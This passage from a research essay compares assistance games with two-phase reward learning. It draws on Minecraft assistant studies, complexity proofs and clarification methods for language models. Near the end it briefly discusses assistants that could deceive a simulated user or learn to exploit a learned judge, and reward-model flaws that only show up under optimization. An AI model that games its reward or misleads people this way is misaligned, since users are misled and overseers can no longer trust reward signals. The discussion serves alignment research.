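Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the assistance-trained one and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-trained assistant than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, they rated it 3.1, the fine-tuned one 1.7 and the human 4.0. Participants especially liked how the assistance-trained assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

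How well an assistant worked also depended on which of eight kinds of simulated people it had practiced with. Assistants did worst after practicing with near-perfect builders, who work much faster than real people, and best after practicing with simulated people that combined imitation of real players with some planning. The data for the imitation came from only five players.

### Changing one thing at a time

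The Minecraft game would allow a more direct test of the two designs. A researcher could let the person build alone for the first few minutes, freeze the assistant's prediction of the house, and have the same search plan the rest of the work from that prediction. This two-phase learner would have the same network, goals and model of the person as the original assistant, and it would need no human ratings of single movements. An alternating learner could update its prediction between moves but hold it fixed inside each search. The difference in performance between the two-phase and alternating learners would measure how much the assistant gains from new evidence. The difference between the alternating learner and the original assistant would measure how much it gains by planning for that evidence.

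Even this test would miss some of the reasons for preferring assistance. A misplaced block loses a point, but breaking it wins the point back, so an assistant gains little by keeping options open. The assistant and the person can watch each other but can't talk, so the assistant never has to decide whether a question is worth the person's time. A program that knows the plan supplies the reward, so the assistant can't earn reward by misleading someone into approving its work.

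The experiments also fix the goal in advance. The Minecraft players worked from a blueprint, and Fern and colleagues told their players what to fetch or cook. In earlier informal trials, they had let people choose their own goals, and some changed their minds halfway through.

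## The costs of merging learning and acting

The integrated systems in those experiments were harder to build than the systems they were compared with. Javdani and colleagues had to approximate their planning problem, and the Minecraft assistant needed a simulated builder to train with. Keeping learning and acting separate avoids some of both difficulties, and it lets people examine the learned reward function before a robot acts on it.

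### Planning over beliefs

Once a two-phase robot has finished learning, planning with its average reward is an ordinary decision problem. If the kitchen has 1,000 possible states, the robot needs 1,000 values, which standard methods can find in reasonable time.

An assistant needs a value for every combination of state and belief. If the robot has five possible actions in each round and Alice has four, one round can go 20 ways and ten rounds 20^10 ways, or about 10 trillion. Some of these histories lead to the same belief, but in general each may require a different next action.

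Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem. Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a power of the size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take much longer. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a power of the size, but may take exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

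Fern and Tadepalli studied whether any assistant can earn at least a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. They proved that for hidden-goal problems this question is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. For POMDPs in general, the same question is only NP-complete when effects are predictable. Hidden-goal problems remain harder because the person may still act at random, which introduces the randomness that the actions' effects lack.

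The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice and the robot take turns setting a row of switches, and Alice sets hers by flipping a coin. Her hidden goal is one rule from a list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". The robot earns a reward of 1 if the final row satisfies her rule. Because her moves are random, the robot can't learn her rule from them, so it can be certain of its reward only if it can satisfy every rule on the list however the coins fall. Deciding whether it can is a known PSPACE-complete problem, and a method that solved every hidden-goal problem would solve this one too.

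Real people rarely hide their goals so well, and Fern and Tadepalli call the problems used in their proof pathological. They also studied the helper-action version, in which the person ignores unhelpful offers.

| Problem | What the assistant optimizes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, predictable world | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, world with chance events | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
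| Helper actions, predictable world, a few acceptable actions per goal | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Helper actions, predictable world, one acceptable action per goal | Worst-case regret | In P |

These results concern the best possible assistant. The myopic assistant described earlier makes few wrong offers in every helper-action problem, including those in the second row, so a simple assistant can do well even on problems that are very hard to solve exactly.

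Separating learning from acting doesn't remove the difficulty if the robot chooses its own questions, because choosing a series of them also requires planning over beliefs. Boutilier's small example took hours of computing in 2002. Separation saves the most computation when the robot learns from a fixed set of evidence.

### How far approximations have moved the limit

*AssistanceZero* explains that the Minecraft assistant avoids listing all 10^400 possible houses by predicting the probability of each of ten block types at each grid position. With 1,100 positions, its network outputs 11,000 numbers. Because the network treats each position separately, its prediction can't represent "the walls are either all stone or all wood". But the reward is a sum over positions, so the separate probabilities are enough to value the next block, and the network predicts again as soon as the person places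 a stone block.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* takes the opposite approach and covers problems that are easy to solve exactly. In these tasks, the person can always choose an action that identifies her goal, and both players can work out which action that is, so the robot knows the goal after one step. A planner that assumes its uncertainty is about to disappear, as Javdani and colleagues' did, is normally too optimistic, but in these tasks the assumption is correct.

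Neither approach suits requests in ordinary language, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) criticizes existing assistance games for this reason and proposes extending them to represent open-ended, changing preferences in natural language.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a working method for language models. The model writes several guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then applies the decision rule by simulating the user's answers to estimate what each question is worth, and asks only if this outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying.

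They tested the method on Patel and colleagues' household tasks, in which users have unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model that Patel and colleagues had trained to ask questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model.

But the method asked all its questions before it committed to a plan, while its competitors could ask as they worked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this put their method at a disadvantage. It also means their best evidence for reasoning about the value of information comes from a system that finishes learning before it acts. They list mixing questions freely with work and looking more than one question ahead as problems for future research.

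The pie plan requires an assistant to talk and to mix learning with work. The Minecraft assistant mixes learning with work but can't talk, and this method allows talking but keeps learning separate from work.

### What the robot has to predict about people

A two-phase robot needs a model of the person's feedback. If it can ask four questions about two possible dishes, it needs eight sets of probabilities, one for each pairing of question and dish. An assistant also has to predict how the person will respond to its work. With 50 situations, ten robot actions and two dishes, that takes 1,000 sets. Each set is a prediction that can be wrong, even though nobody writes them out one by one.

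Suppose Alice is equally likely to want soup or stew. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and asking her has a penalty of 1, so asking is worth 9. An assistant could instead start making soup and, if she objects, switch to stew at a loss of 1. If it predicts that she always objects to the wrong dish, this plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, so the assistant starts the soup without asking.

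In fact Alice is polite and objects only two times in five, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 9 = 6.8. The same error makes the assistant certain that she wants soup if she stays quiet, although the correct probability is 0.625. A two-phase robot asks at the start and earns 9, without having to predict whether she will object.

Now suppose Alice wants the same dish for thirty evenings, but she carelessly names the wrong dish one time in five when asked. Both robots think this happens one time in a hundred, so after she says "soup", both believe she wants soup with probability 0.99. If she wanted stew, the two-phase robot serves soup on all thirty evenings. The assistant sees her leave the first bowl half full. She does this one time in 50 with a dish she wanted and nine times in ten with one she didn't, so the assistant's belief in soup falls to about 0.69, and it asks her again.

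The assistant therefore makes more predictions that could be wrong, but it also has more chances to notice an error. It can notice an error only if its model gives that error some probability from the start, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method makes the same choice between asking and waiting for a correction. In a test on ambiguous questions, it asked less when the user could correct its answer afterward, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The simulated user was instructed to correct any answer that missed the point. The assistant's model of the user differed from this simulator, and the results also held when the researchers made the simulated user inattentive. They haven't yet tested the method with real users, who may, like Alice, be too polite to correct a wrong answer.

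### When she acts to be understood

The assistant also needs to know whether the person is choosing her actions partly to inform it. In the main example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. After two blocks, someone building A has to place the next block at the side, while someone building B can place it at the side or on top.

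Suppose the robot's belief in A is 0.3, and it assumes that the person thinks only about building. It expects a builder of B to choose the side half the time. If she places a block at the side, its belief in A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46, so it goes on to build B. If she places a block on top, A is no longer possible. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it, and the same is true for any starting belief in A below one third.

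A robot that expects her to make herself understood instead infers that a block at the side means A, because if she wanted B she would have put the block on top, where there is no ambiguity. She can now get either shape by choosing where to put the block.

If this reading is wrong, the robot makes more errors. A person who wants B and thinks only about building will choose the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. With the same starting belief, this robot errs 35 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the other robot. If the person does try to be understood, the error rates are 0 and 30 percent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges earlier doubts about robots that assume people are teaching them, but argues that such a robot gives the person more control over the outcome, however accurate the model is. The example supports this, because a person who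 sees the robot misread her once can learn which move to make.

### How good the models are

Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* object that methods of this kind rely on a satisfactory account of how people's preferences relate to their observable behavior, and that nobody has one. One of them still likes the approach and calls it a first step.

The objection applies to two-phase learning too. Shah told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2020) that existing techniques for inferring what people want assumed that people behave optimally, which is "clearly false". People have systematic biases that are hard to write down in full, so he had tried to have a neural network learn them from data.

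The Minecraft researchers compared several simulated builders with real players to measure how much the choice of model matters. They used cross-entropy, a score that is higher when a model gives low probability to what people did.

| Simulated builder | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House built after 3 minutes (%) | House built after 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to earn reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 79 | 100 |
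| Trained only to imitate people | 1.89 | 9 | 71 |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 25 | 95 |

The reward-trained builder, which is close to the noisily rational model, predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. The imitator predicted each action best but fell behind over a whole house, probably because small errors accumulated. *AssistanceZero* shows that a model can predict the next action well and still mislead an assistant that plans many steps ahead. A two-phase learner that needs only the next answer is less affected by this problem.

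Some researchers don't model goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that learns from existing human text and doesn't try to infer what the programmer wants. It writes the longest continuation that is sufficiently predictable according to a language model, then stops. This saves the programmer from writing routine code while leaving them the design decisions. The method must still predict what people would write, but not how they would react to the assistant. But it can't ask questions or help with decisions that depend on the programmer's goal.

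### Examining and reusing a learned reward

The learning phase of a two-phase system produces a reward function that people can test by itself. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned that its owner scores coffee at 10, hot chocolate at 5 and tea at −2. If she reads the list and remembers that her doctor told her to avoid milk, she can correct the score for hot chocolate before the robot makes any. A new robot with different arms could use the same list, because it scores drinks and not movements.

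Testing the phases separately also shows which of them failed. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 language models vague requests from a simulated user and measured whether each model identified the intended task among 15 candidates before starting work. On a shopping test, the models scored between 81 and 88 percent when the request was exact, but picked out the right product only 22 percent of the time on average when it was vague. A single score for the finished purchase would not have shown that nearly all the trouble was in finding out what to buy.

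A reward model that is itself a large neural network is much harder to examine. Nobody can read its billions of parameters as a list of scores, so developers run it on examples, which may not include the behavior that later emerges under optimization. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) described a bias toward long answers that became visible as the policy's responses grew longer. Chang and colleagues (2026) discovered which requests their reward model handled badly by training on different sets of requests and watching the results. In both cases, people learned about the reward by optimizing it, which weakens the claim that they can check it beforehand.

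Good results on human judgments aren't enough either. The faulty reward function in Lang and colleagues' installation example fitted all the comparisons, so more testing against them would not have exposed it.

Reusing reward models has been more successful. Chang and colleagues improved their language model with a reward model that others had published. This saved them from training their own, but they had to find the published model's limits.

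A merged system may have no separate reward model to inspect. If developers train a single network to act, its estimate of what the user wants may be spread through the same parameters that choose its words. The Minecraft assistant does have a separate output that predicts the finished house, which researchers can inspect at any time. But the assistant worked equally well without the search that used this prediction, and when it runs without search, a sensible prediction doesn't prove that its action depended on that prediction.

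Nguyen-Hien and colleagues store the belief as readable sentences, each with a weight, and the program uses them to calculate whether to ask. A user could in principle read the sentences and cross one out. Merging learning with acting therefore doesn't have to hide the belief if the designer builds the system around an explicit one. Dai and colleagues found a way to question systems that have no such list. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate conversation to rank the 15 candidate tasks. The answers need careful handling, because the largest Qwen model was confidently right more often than the smallest but also confidently wrong more often.

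Even if a designer can read an assistant's belief about the reward, that belief is harder to approve in advance than a fixed reward. The designer can check a two-phase robot's learned reward once, because it doesn't change afterward. An assistant keeps updating its belief, and after ten yes-or-no observations it could hold any of up to 1,024 beliefs, so the designer has to test the update rule instead of a single result. However, a fixed reward may no longer describe what the robot's owner wants if those wants change.

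### Training large neural networks

Shah, who made the case for assistance in 2020, has since argued in online discussions that it fits poorly with how developers now build AI. He describes training a large neural network as a search over programs for one that does well on the training objective. The intelligent part is the program the search finds, so if developers want the benefits of assistance, that program has to be uncertain about what people want and reduce that uncertainty by observing them.

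Training gives developers no direct way to ensure this, because it constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs would behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them would reason like an assistant. Shah would be much more enthusiastic about assistance if advanced AI were being built with explicit planning algorithms, where a programmer writes the belief and the objective into the system. He still finds the framework useful for thinking about how a system should behave after deployment, when there is a person to learn from. He is less sure how it applies to training, which mostly happens without one.

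Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who built the Minecraft assistant, propose in *AssistanceZero* to train a model with a simulated user. The user's and the model's chat messages would be the actions of the game. Developers would collect a large set of written task descriptions, and each conversation would begin with one that only the simulated user can see. A language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play the user. When the conversation ended, another language model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

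Because the reward would cover the whole conversation, it would encourage the assistant to ask useful questions. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still have to satisfy a judge who knows the task. For programming, they suggest tests hidden from the user, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user missed.

Training a language model assistant with a simulated user and a judge moves the difficulties elsewhere. The list of task descriptions serves as the set of possible goals, and the simulated user as the model of the person. The judge is a learned reward with its own weaknesses, which a capable assistant could learn to exploit. Standard reinforcement learning might also fail to find the useful behavior, as PPO did in Minecraft, where early penalties for wrong blocks taught the assistant to build almost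 nothing. A language model starts with far more knowledge of what people usually want, so it may not get stuck in the same way.

Shah's objection would still apply to a model trained like this, which might ask good questions about tasks like those on the list but stop asking when a user wanted something unusual. The Minecraft assistant did help with houses that weren't in its training data. This is some evidence that learned assistance can carry over to new goals, though every goal was a house in the same game.

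The 2026 experiments on language models suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce this behavior by itself. GPT-5.4 committed to a task within about two turns in all three of Dai and colleagues' settings (shopping, programming and professional work). The researchers ran the models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest, but more reasoning may not help. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini above low, it asked for very few clarifications.

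Dai and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to find out what the simulated user wanted. The training reward was higher when the model ranked the true task higher, and it fell slightly with every turn. With the reward weights used for evaluation, moving the true task up one place was worth about five extra turns. Training improved the model, but it still did worse than people, who identified the intended task 48 percent of the time in the same setting.

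This is encouraging for the proposal to train with simulated users, because the model learned to seek information that nobody had given it. But each training conversation ended when the model committed to a task, before it did any of the work. The model was practicing the learning phase of a two-phase system, and had no opportunity to learn when to begin the work, such as making the crust.
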